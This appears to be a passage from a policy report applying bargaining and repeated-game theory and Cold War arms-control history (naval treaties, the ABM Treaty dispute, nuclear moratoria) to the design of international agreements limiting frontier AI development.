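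In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and both states discount the future by 10% a year. They reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. If they discount the future by only 5%, the same formula gives 39%, and the average delay doubles from one year to two. These figures come from the slowest of several equilibria.

In Fearon's reading of the early Cold War, the prospect of facing the Soviet Union for decades gave the United States a reason to delay agreement, though it should also have made cooperation easier. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever. On that view, the United States would get better terms by waiting, even though the arms race was expensive. Governments also held out in the round of world trade negotiations that ended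 in 1967, making the key concessions only just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired.

Fearon acknowledges that the argument predicts long standoffs only in some cases. It is strongest when there are few possible deals. When many compromises are possible, the theory makes no clear prediction. Governments' patience is also hard to measure. Because governments rarely bargain seriously over a deal they think they could not enforce, a study of actual negotiations will understate how large an obstacle cheating is.

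Other research on treaty design suggests two ways to reduce the stakes of the initial bargain. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that limiting how long an agreement lasts insures governments against events they cannot foresee. The typical agreement in the random sample used in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) has a limited duration. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) finds that agreements are easier to reach and last longer if they include an escape clause. Such a clause lets a government temporarily set aside its obligations when political pressure at home becomes too strong, provided it accepts a penalty fixed in advance.

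Both devices fit trade better than AI. A country that raises a tariff for a year can lower it again, but one that uses a year's exemption to train a far more capable system keeps that system. A short, renewable agreement looks more promising, since neither party would have to accept its place in the race permanently. Fearon's model implies that states will settle faster if the gains from cooperation are available only for a short time or if going without an agreement is costly, so governments that take the danger of an AI race seriously have less reason to hold out.

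### Three Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation

McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary*, a March 2023 study from the research organisation CNA, compares three attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce nuclear risks.

- **Open Skies, 1955.** President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other fly over its territory, so that both could see that neither was preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected the idea within two weeks.
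- **The test moratorium, 1958–61.** In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did too. After seven months and a rush of last-minute tests, all three stopped. The moratorium lasted almost three years, while talks on a treaty stalled over how to verify one, and ended when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.
- **NATO nuclear sharing, 1964–66.** Washington had been planning a nuclear force shared among its allies, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. The two governments agreed on terms that denied West Germany its own nuclear weapons, and this opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

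McDonnell concludes that such cooperation is more likely to begin and last when policymakers do not think it will change the balance between the two powers, when they are willing to give up easy short-term gains for a distant benefit, and when cheating is hard to conceal. One such gain was propaganda, and both sides were often tempted to wreck the talks and publicly blame the other.

McDonnell took all three cases from one rivalry and chose them partly to include both successes and failures, so they cannot show how much each circumstance matters. Open Skies is also a doubtful test of the effect of patience. According to Fearon, Dulles supported the proposal mainly to deflect pressure for arms control while the United States was doing well in the arms race. In this case, taking a long view worked against cooperation.

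The finding about the balance of power is the least encouraging for AI. The successful agreement preserved the existing balance in Europe, and McDonnell recommends seeking agreements on subjects where neither side would gain disproportionately, such as nuclear safety. A pause in frontier AI would directly affect the balance by locking in or changing who is ahead. The closest parallel may be the moratorium, which was preceded by a rush of tests. Announcing an AI pause would similarly give every developer a reason to start its largest training run before the pause began.

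### What if a breakout leaves no later round?

The cheating threshold assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a breakout brings a decisive advantage, it cannot. Suppose there is a chance, s, that a breakout is decisive, in which case the cheat goes on getting T in every later round. Otherwise both race from then on, as before. Repeating the derivation gives a new condition:

d(1 − s) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

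The chance that the dealings continue and the victim can still hit back must therefore exceed the threshold. With Gan's payoffs and a 90% chance of another round, cheating is deterred as long as the chance of a decisive breakout is below about 65%. If T is 10, that limit falls to about 7%. If every breakout is decisive, s is 1 and the prospect of future dealings cannot deter cheating, however long they would otherwise last.

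A longer future then increases the temptation, because the winner enjoys the victory for longer. With Gan's payoffs, a breakout that is certain to be decisive is worth 1.4 more than complying when the continuation probability is 50%, and 7 more when it is 90%. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) similarly argue that in conflict generally, players who value the future more also gain more from eliminating an opponent, and their laboratory experiment largely supported this. Fearon notes the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can leave its opponents too weak to punish it.

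Gan's game does not rely on later punishment, because a breakout that the rival fails to answer in time decides the outcome. Instead, the rival must have at least a 32% chance of discovering the breakout in time to respond. This is the same 0.32 threshold, applied to timely detection instead of future dealings.

But overtaking a rival may not be decisive. In Gan's main scenario, a state that starts six months behind cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader after 12 months. Even if the leader does nothing until the pause ends, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after resuming work. The follower had made most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, so once ahead it had to rely on its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. In this scenario, cheating is decisive only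 if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something irreversible. Rivals that were more evenly matched would have less protection of this kind.

The incentive to cheat also depends on when governments expect a decisive technology to arrive, since its arrival could end the dealings no matter who builds it. Suppose the choices come once a year and T is 10. A government that sees an even chance of such a technology within two years faces a continuation probability of about 71%, below the threshold of 83%, and does better by cheating. One that sees an even chance within ten years faces about 93% and does better by complying. The break-even point is just under four years. Two governments with the same payoffs could therefore judge the same agreement differently if they believe different forecasts. A run of technical breakthroughs could also shorten those forecasts and undo an agreement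 that both had been keeping.

Shorter rounds make cheating easier to deter. If each side could detect and respond to cheating within three months instead of a year, and the one-off gain from cheating shrank in proportion, the break-even point would fall to about eleven months.

### Sharing technology to keep the rival in the race

The leader can keep retaliation possible by making sure that the laggard does not fall too far behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models such a bargain between two states doing AI research. Ordinary discoveries bring some benefit, but any discovery might turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that rewards whichever state reaches it first and harms the other in every later period. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

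Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends and both go back to pursuing their own interests.

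Stafford and Trager find that when the stakes are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. They illustrate this with an example in which they measure the gap in discoveries:

- **One discovery.** The laggard has a good chance of overtaking the leader, so it prefers to race.
- **Two discoveries.** The laggard would probably lose a race, but is still close enough to worry the leader. Both prefer the bargain.
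- **Three or more.** The leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad as in the example, no gap between the leader and the laggard makes a deal possible. The laggard would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to give something up to avoid one. If ordinary discoveries have little value, a laggard far enough behind drops out without any deal, but if they are very valuable, no gap prevents a race.

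Paying the laggard to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader paid, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. This can happen when transformative AI is probably a long way off, or when accidents are likely or very harmful, because secret research is then not worth doing.

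One historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft did not offer that access. Countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the superpowers added a duty to share peaceful technology. Historians disagree about how far the treaty was a bargain, and some evidence suggests that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. This is a serious warning for AI, where ordinary and dangerous technology are harder to separate.

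The treaty's nuclear powers also already had their weapons, whereas an AI bargain would require the trailing state to let its rival build transformative AI first. China would have to accept that the United States will build it and that no retaliation will be possible afterwards. A government that expects the winner to dominate it would have little reason to agree unless it was already convinced that it would lose the race.

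## How do limits on aggressive capabilities change the incentives?

The prospect of future dealings cannot deter a breakout that leaves its victim unable to respond. Limits on aggressive capabilities address this problem more directly by reducing what a state can win by breaking out (T) and improving the outcome for a state whose rival breaks out (S). Most thinking about such limits comes from the study of arms races.

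### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states that want only to keep what they have may still arm against each other. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. AI raises the same problem, because a system that a state builds to find flaws in its own computer networks can also find flaws in a rival's.

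The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defense has the advantage. If a dollar spent on attack can overcome a dollar spent on defense, both sides will tend to buy offensive weapons and an arms race is likely. If striking first is better than waiting, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

Cooperation also depends on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and will have some warning when a rival starts preparing to attack. The two sides can also agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis combines this question with whether attack or defence has the advantage, which gives four possible situations.

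| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may still pay | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

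Beliefs about whether technology favors attack or defense can matter more than the technology. Trenches and machine guns favored defense, but before 1914 European leaders thought that attack had a large advantage and that whoever moved first would win quickly, so they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous situation. Jervis argues that if they had understood that defense was stronger, Europe would have been in the safest situation.

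Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between offensive and defensive systems. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on its ability to retaliate. A system that could shoot down a rival's missiles or find its submarines would take away the rival's ability to retaliate, so it would be offensive in effect even if its owner wanted it only for protection. An AI system that did either would be threatening for the same reason.

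### What a limit does to the payoffs

Suppose a limit makes a breakout less useful, so that T falls from 3.2 to 2.8 in Gan's example while the other payoffs stay the same. The cheating threshold then falls from 0.32 to 0.3 / 1.8, or about 0.17. This fairly small cut in T has a large effect because it more than halves the gain from cheating.

The limit also makes it possible to deter cheating when a breakout is more likely to be decisive. With a 90% chance of another round, cheating is deterred as long as the chance that a breakout would be decisive is no more than about 81%, compared with about 65% without the limit.

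Protecting the victim makes a state more willing to start cooperating, but it does not change the cheating threshold. The last column below uses risk dominance, the stricter test from the laboratory studies.

| | Cheating threshold | Continuation probability needed under the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| T cut from 3.2 to 2.8 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| S raised from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
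| Both changes | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Protection matters even more in an assurance game, where fear of being cheated is the only reason to race. In the earlier example, with C at 2.5, T at 2.2, R at 1.0 and S at 0.4, a state needed to be 67% confident that its rival would hold back. Now let S rise to 0.8, and let q be the confidence needed:

1. If the rival holds back, holding back too is better by 2.5 − 2.2, or 0.3.
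2. If the rival advances, holding back is worse by 1.0 − 0.8, or 0.2.
3. The two balance when 0.3q = 0.2(1 − q), which gives q = 0.4, or 40%.

Jervis adds that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to guess. Americans disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a time, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

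A state can also gain by making its rival safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, although this would make it harder for the United States to threaten them.

A state can have too much protection, however. If its payoff for cooperating while its rival defects (S) rises above its payoff for mutual defection (P), the game turns into chicken, and its threat to answer a breakout is no longer believable. According to Jervis, the best case is a state that loses little if its rival cheats but loses a lot if cooperation collapses for good.

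Rivals can also make cheating less attractive by raising C. Gan considers an agreement in which both countries do the same amount of safety research during a pause. In the model's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoffs raises C to 2.6 and lowers the cheating threshold to 0.27.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States and Japan faced a security dilemma in the Pacific. An American fleet strong enough to defend the Philippines, then an American colony, could also threaten Japan's home islands. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii.

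Battleships serve for both attack and defense, so the treaty relied on fleet size and distance to make attack difficult. Japan could still have captured the Philippines, but its fleet was too small to go much further. An American fleet would have had to cross the Pacific without protected bases while Japanese submarines and cruisers wore it down. Jervis quotes a Japanese diplomat who described Japan's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

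Naval competition shifted to cruisers because the treaty did not cap their number. At a conference in London in 1930, Japan asked for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60%. Japan's spokesman said the difference would make an American attack possible, and American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's control of its own waters. Ten percentage points were therefore enough to make a defensive limit look like preparation for an attack.

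The Washington Naval Treaty lasted almost fifteen years. In December 1934, after failing to win equality with the American and British fleets, Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. By then Japan had seized Manchuria. The limits had worked while both countries were willing to accept what the other held, but they could not stop Japan from wanting more.

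One treaty from a fairly peaceful decade cannot prove that limits on offensive weapons prevent conflict. Jervis also points out that such treaties are rare, either because states do not always want their rivals to be safe or because they cannot agree on which weapons are offensive.

The treaty's end also shows why warning time matters. Battleships took years to build, so two years' notice gave the other signatories a chance to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement. That would let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider building a large data centre, which has taken as little as four months. But the remaining members would also have only four months to respond if a major power left to race.

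### What could states limit in AI?

The broadest option is a cap on the computing power used to train AI systems. It holds back harmless capabilities as well as dangerous ones, so a state that breaks the agreement starts further from a decisive advantage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It sets a lower cap of 10^23 for further training of existing models, because developers had already built 50 to 100 models above the main cap by mid-2025.

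Experts are far from agreeing on the right level for a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them name a cap, and the highest caps are a thousand times the lowest.

Even under a cap on computing power, Finke expects AI to keep improving through better data and algorithms, much as naval competition moved from battleships to cruisers. The 2025 treaty's drafters say they would prefer limits based on what a system can do.

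States could instead restrict particular capabilities or uses, such as designing weapons or attacking computer networks. Developers could remove the capability from a system or train the system to refuse requests to use it. Neither method is reliable today. Users often get around refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can undo the refusal training at little expense.

Another possibility is to strengthen defenses, which raises S without requiring the rival to give anything up. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) proposes that the American government pay to fix security flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Since people everywhere use this software, Chinese networks would become safer too.

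But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive capabilities, and that nobody yet knows how to steer the balance reliably towards defence. It cites a study suggesting that attack already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. For cyberattacks, the balance is difficult even to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several competing measures, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are, so a defensive programme could look successful by one measure and not by another.

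### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

A state could also keep its lead but bind itself not to use it to threaten its rival's survival. Some bargains require the trailing state to let the leader build transformative AI first, which leaves the trailing state exposed afterwards. This commitment would give it some protection. Brundage and Werner argue that the United States should reassure China in this way. A Chinese government that saw American AI as a threat to its rule might neglect safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or even go to war.

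*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. The paper calls this strategy "restraint", but unlike mutual restraint, it would not require the United States to slow its AI development.

They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty that seems severe to the United States today might be trivial if a decisive advantage gave it overwhelming power and a much larger economy. Second, intentions change. A new president might not share the old one's aims, and a government might behave differently once it had such power.

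#### Why most signals fail

Patell and Guest find that making a sacrifice does not work well here as a way for a government to show peaceful intentions, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice. An aggressive government expects to dominate its rival once its AI is ready, so it has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a war before then. Any sacrifice large enough to deter it would also deter a peaceful government.

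A penalty for breaking the promise works better. In the model, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, both peaceful and aggressive governments make the promise and keep it. The rival does not learn which kind it faces, but it does not need to know, because either kind will keep the promise.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Damage to the country's reputation probably wouldn't be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to do so.

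#### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, none of which would be enough alone:

- **Diplomacy.** Regular talks would give the rival repeated evidence about American aims, though promises made in private cost nothing.
- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
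- **Appointments and oversight.** The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and the Pentagon could tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes that involve AI.
- **War powers.** Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent retaliation.

The details of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Some of these measures could also backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

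#### Stronger but speculative mechanisms

Three other mechanisms would impose larger penalties or physically prevent an attack.

With **escrow**, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. For example, it might place AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked its rival. But the chips might be worth far less than victory, and a country with a decisive advantage might take them back by force. Even then, it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking one of them.

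**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The rival would have to be sure that the United States did not also have a large stock of ordinary weapons, and that nobody could trick the shields into detecting an attack that had not happened. A simpler version would switch a weapon off when it crossed a border, since the weapon would only need to determine its own location.

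**Automatic degradation** would damage or lock the attacker's own assets after a first strike, for example by cutting the power to its military data centers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partly similar arrangement, in which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. If the penalty were the loss of a country's main defenses, a false alarm could be disastrous.

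Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today. Some also depend on technology that does not exist.

#### When could the promise work?

The promise is hardest to make credible when the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Even a small remaining doubt about the promise may then be intolerable. Patell and Guest express this as a choice between attacking now, with a loss of c, and accepting a chance p of a much larger loss V later. The rival will hold off only if p is no greater than c / V.

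Suppose, for illustration, that a war would do the rival 20 units of harm and losing its sovereignty would do it 100. It will then attack if it sees more than a 20% chance of losing its sovereignty.

- If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the promise must convince it that the chance of misuse is 20% or less.
- If it sees an even chance that such an advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it, the overall chance of the advantage is 25%. The rival will hold off as long as it puts the chance of misuse at 80% or less.

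If a decisive advantage is uncertain, a fairly weak promise could be enough. Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty more realistic than certainty. They add that the promise might not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up later. But the uncertainty could disappear quickly if AI kept advancing, so modest measures might stop working just when the danger became greatest.

### Can a limit remove the danger but keep the benefits?

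The main objection to all these limits is that the same AI capabilities serve attack, defense and ordinary business. A system that writes software for a bank may also be able to write malicious code. A limit that covers only obviously military systems may therefore remove little of the danger. Patell and Guest point out that even an AI with no ability to design weapons could contribute to research that led to them. If the limit covers that research too, it may block new medicines and other benefits.

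The cut in T from 3.2 to 2.8 assumed that the limit affected only a breakout. If the limit instead reduces the value of controlling AI in every case, from 4 to 3.5 in Gan's formula, T still falls to 2.8, but C falls to about 2.3 and R to about 0.9. The cheating threshold is then 0.27 instead of 0.17, so the limit helps much less.

The limit could even make cheating more tempting than it would be with no limit. This would happen if the limit cut T to 2.8 and left R at 1.0, but reduced each side's benefits from mutual restraint by more than about 0.27.

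Diplomats faced the same objection at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if nobody could draw an exact line between the two. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful for attack, but the negotiations failed.

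Simon's reply probably applies to some military uses of AI. A system for tracking a rival's missile submarines has little commercial value, so banning it would cost the economy almost nothing. Even this system is not purely aggressive, because navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping.

The Washington treaty suggests that states can also limit how much of a dual-use capability each side has and where it keeps it, without deciding whether the capability is offensive. But an AI model, unlike a battleship, can be copied or moved across an ocean in seconds, so limits on location would have to apply to chips and data centres.

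Brundage and Werner compare AI with nuclear technology, which also has closely connected civilian and military uses. The United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power to other countries and still signed several arms control agreements, so dual use does not rule out an agreement. But nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Dangerous AI capabilities have no equally distinctive ingredient, since the chips that produce them also run ordinary services.

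A broad limit may also be easier to accept if it is temporary, because states would then postpone many of the benefits instead of giving them up. Finke notes that most proposed limits on AI development are meant to be temporary, and favors raising a cap on computing power in stages as the risks come under control. Each increase would allow some of the postponed benefits, but it would also bring a state considering breaking the limit closer to a decisive advantage.

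## Why must rivals agree on what counts as keeping the bargain?

Retaliation deters cheating only if each side can tell when the other has cheated, and vague terms make this hard. A state may do something it believes the agreement allows, and its rival may take it for a breach and retaliate. A state that is cheating can also claim that the text permits what it did, which leaves its rival unsure whether to respond.

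### What one misread move can do

Suppose two states both play Tit for Tat, each copying the other's last move. In round 1, B mistakes A's restraint for an advance. This example uses Gan's payoffs.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Holds back | Advances | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | Advances | Holds back | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Holds back | Advances | 0.6 | 3.2 |

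B retaliates in round 2 for a breach that never happened. A retaliates for that in round 3, while B copies A's restraint from round 2. They keep taking turns retaliating, and each averages 1.9 per round instead of 2.5. A second error may restore restraint, but it may also make both race at once. If errors keep occurring, however rarely, the two states will eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves, and each will average about 1.8 per round.

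A state can break the cycle by playing a more forgiving strategy, Tit for Two Tats, and retaliating only after two apparent breaches in a row. If it misreads one move in 20, the chance that it misreads both of two given moves in a row is only one in 400. But a rival that understands this strategy can advance every other round, never face retaliation and average a payoff of 2.85.

A state could instead overlook apparent breaches at random, with probability g, so that its rival never knows which ones it can get away with. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round:

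1. A rival that cheats once gains 3.2 − 2.5, or 0.7.
2. To end any retaliation, it must hold back for a round while the victim advances, which costs it 2.5 − 0.6, or 1.9.
3. Cheating does not pay if 0.9 × (1 − g) × 1.9 is at least 0.7, so g can be as high as 0.59.

If a breakout is worth 3.2, the victim can overlook more than half of all apparent breaches. But if it is worth 10, one round of retaliation is too little to deter it, even if the victim overlooks nothing. Rivals most need clear terms when a single breach is worth a lot, because that is when forgiving apparent breaches is riskiest.

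### How people handle errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people play when moves can go wrong. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7-in-8 chance of another round. In each round a player could give up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group. A computer reversed one choice in eight in the main groups, one in sixteen in one comparison group, and none in another. Players knew the error rate but could not tell whether a partner's hostile move was deliberate.

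The table shows the results from the last four games in the groups where cooperating gave the partner 8 points.

| | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first hostile move | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Players who knew that errors could happen were slower to retaliate. Despite this restraint, cooperation fell sharply when the error rate was one in eight, though at one in sixteen they cooperated about as much as with no errors.

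Patient players also did better when cooperating gave the partner 8 points and one move in eight was changed by error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, earned 29.7 points per game, more than any other strategy people used. Tit for Tat earned 29.0, the grim trigger 24.0, and never cooperating 21.0. But when cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, never cooperating did best. FORRT, a project that tracks repeat experiments, lists one successful replication, from 2016.

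Errors in the laboratory were random, but a disagreement about terms keeps recurring. Suppose A believes the agreement allows a certain kind of AI training and B believes it does not. B sees a breach every year, so even a patient B will soon retaliate. A then thinks B is punishing it for something the agreement allows, and retaliates in turn. Forgiveness cannot fix this because A will go on doing the same thing, so the two sides have to agree on what the rule is.

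### Why simple lines are easier to hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how people can settle on the same answer without talking. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked just as well, but each person expected the other to think of Grand Central. An answer like this is called a focal point.

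Limits on conflict can work the same way. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have allowed it only in defense, or only against soldiers, but either rule would have led to arguments about particular cases. "No gas" was simpler, and each side could expect the other to recognize it. Once an army had used a little gas, there would have been no obvious place to stop.

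By this reasoning, a complete ban is easier to maintain than a limit on quantity. A cap on computing power has no natural level, which may be one reason proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. A treaty can turn an arbitrary number into a focal point, but only if the parties also agree on how to count computing power.

### The dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against long-range missiles, so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation. They promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land (treaty text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). They defined a missile defense system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which left unclear whether the ban covered new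 technologies, such as lasers in space. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an added clause, Agreed Statement D, required both governments to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles".

The question became urgent after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense research program, in 1983. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed both sides to develop and test systems based on new physical principles, and banned only their deployment. This became known as the "broad" interpretation. Under the older "narrow" one, the ban on developing and testing space-based defenses covered every technology.

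There were serious arguments for both readings. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's archive, argues that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty's other articles already covered future systems. Senator Sam Nunn relied instead on the record of the treaty's ratification. As the Los Angeles Times reported, both countries had by then followed the narrow interpretation for 15 years.

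The two governments had also switched positions. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote in a secret memorandum in October 1985 that in 1972 the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviet Union had resisted. Now that the United States had such a program, it favored the looser reading and the Soviet Union favored the stricter one.

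Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, about 800 kilometers from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviets defended the radar under an exception for radars that track objects in space. Nitze warned that the American case against the radar depended on the intent of the treaty as a whole, so the United States might not gain from reading sentences in isolation to justify its own program. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation only in 1989, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

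The dispute did political damage, though it is hard to say how much. The Los Angeles Times reported that many European allies opposed the new interpretation, and that the treaty's chief American negotiator said it would gut the agreement. Reagan decided to keep to the narrow interpretation in practice. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons because they differed over missile defense. But the American secretary of state, George Shultz, said the issue was a Soviet proposal to change the treaty by confining research to laboratories, so a clearer treaty might not have saved the summit.

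Some officials were by then looking for a measurable limit. According to a State Department record, Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had also worked on the treaty, agreed in early 1987 that the real issue was what counted as a "component" of a missile defense system. They discussed setting numerical thresholds below which testing of lasers and other new devices would be unrestricted. The treaty already used such a threshold to separate large radars from small ones.

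The two countries later used numerical limits to settle a similar question about defenses against shorter-range missiles. In 1995 they agreed on a framework that allowed any such system if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second and its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometers per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometers. Agreed definitions like these can prevent disputes about what is allowed, but they cannot make a government want to keep an agreement. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

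### When military and civilian technology look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) examine why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, so they compare technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish the military uses from the civilian ones, and by how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses are hard to distinguish, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. Inspectors who check a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

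Vaynman and Volpe apply these questions to 24 technologies.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, which states checked through their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, with intrusive inspections | Worst prospects: drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

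Weapons can become easier to tell apart from similar technology. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, and American intelligence could tell them from space rockets. Negotiators then agreed on limits without inspections.

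Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst group, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in the code, and both armies and businesses will use AI everywhere. They suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead of which systems they have, but then a state can respond only after the damage is done.

Their cases come from many periods and political situations, so the pattern cannot prove that technology alone decided the outcome. Their prediction also applies mainly to agreements that would ban military AI while allowing civilian AI. A cap on all large training runs would avoid this distinction, since inspectors would only need to know the size of each run. But inspections could still expose secrets, because the same data centers also serve businesses and armed forces.

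### What could an AI agreement define?

| Subject of agreement | What would count as a breach | Main source of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | A training run above an agreed size | What to include in the total |
| Dangerous capabilities | Building or releasing a system that passes an agreed test of, say, weapon design | How hard the testers tried |
| Banned uses | Using AI for a forbidden purpose | How much human control is enough |
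| Notices of incidents | Failing to report an accident or misuse | What counts as an incident |
| Joint safety research | Withholding agreed work, or using it for other purposes | Whether the work also improved capabilities |

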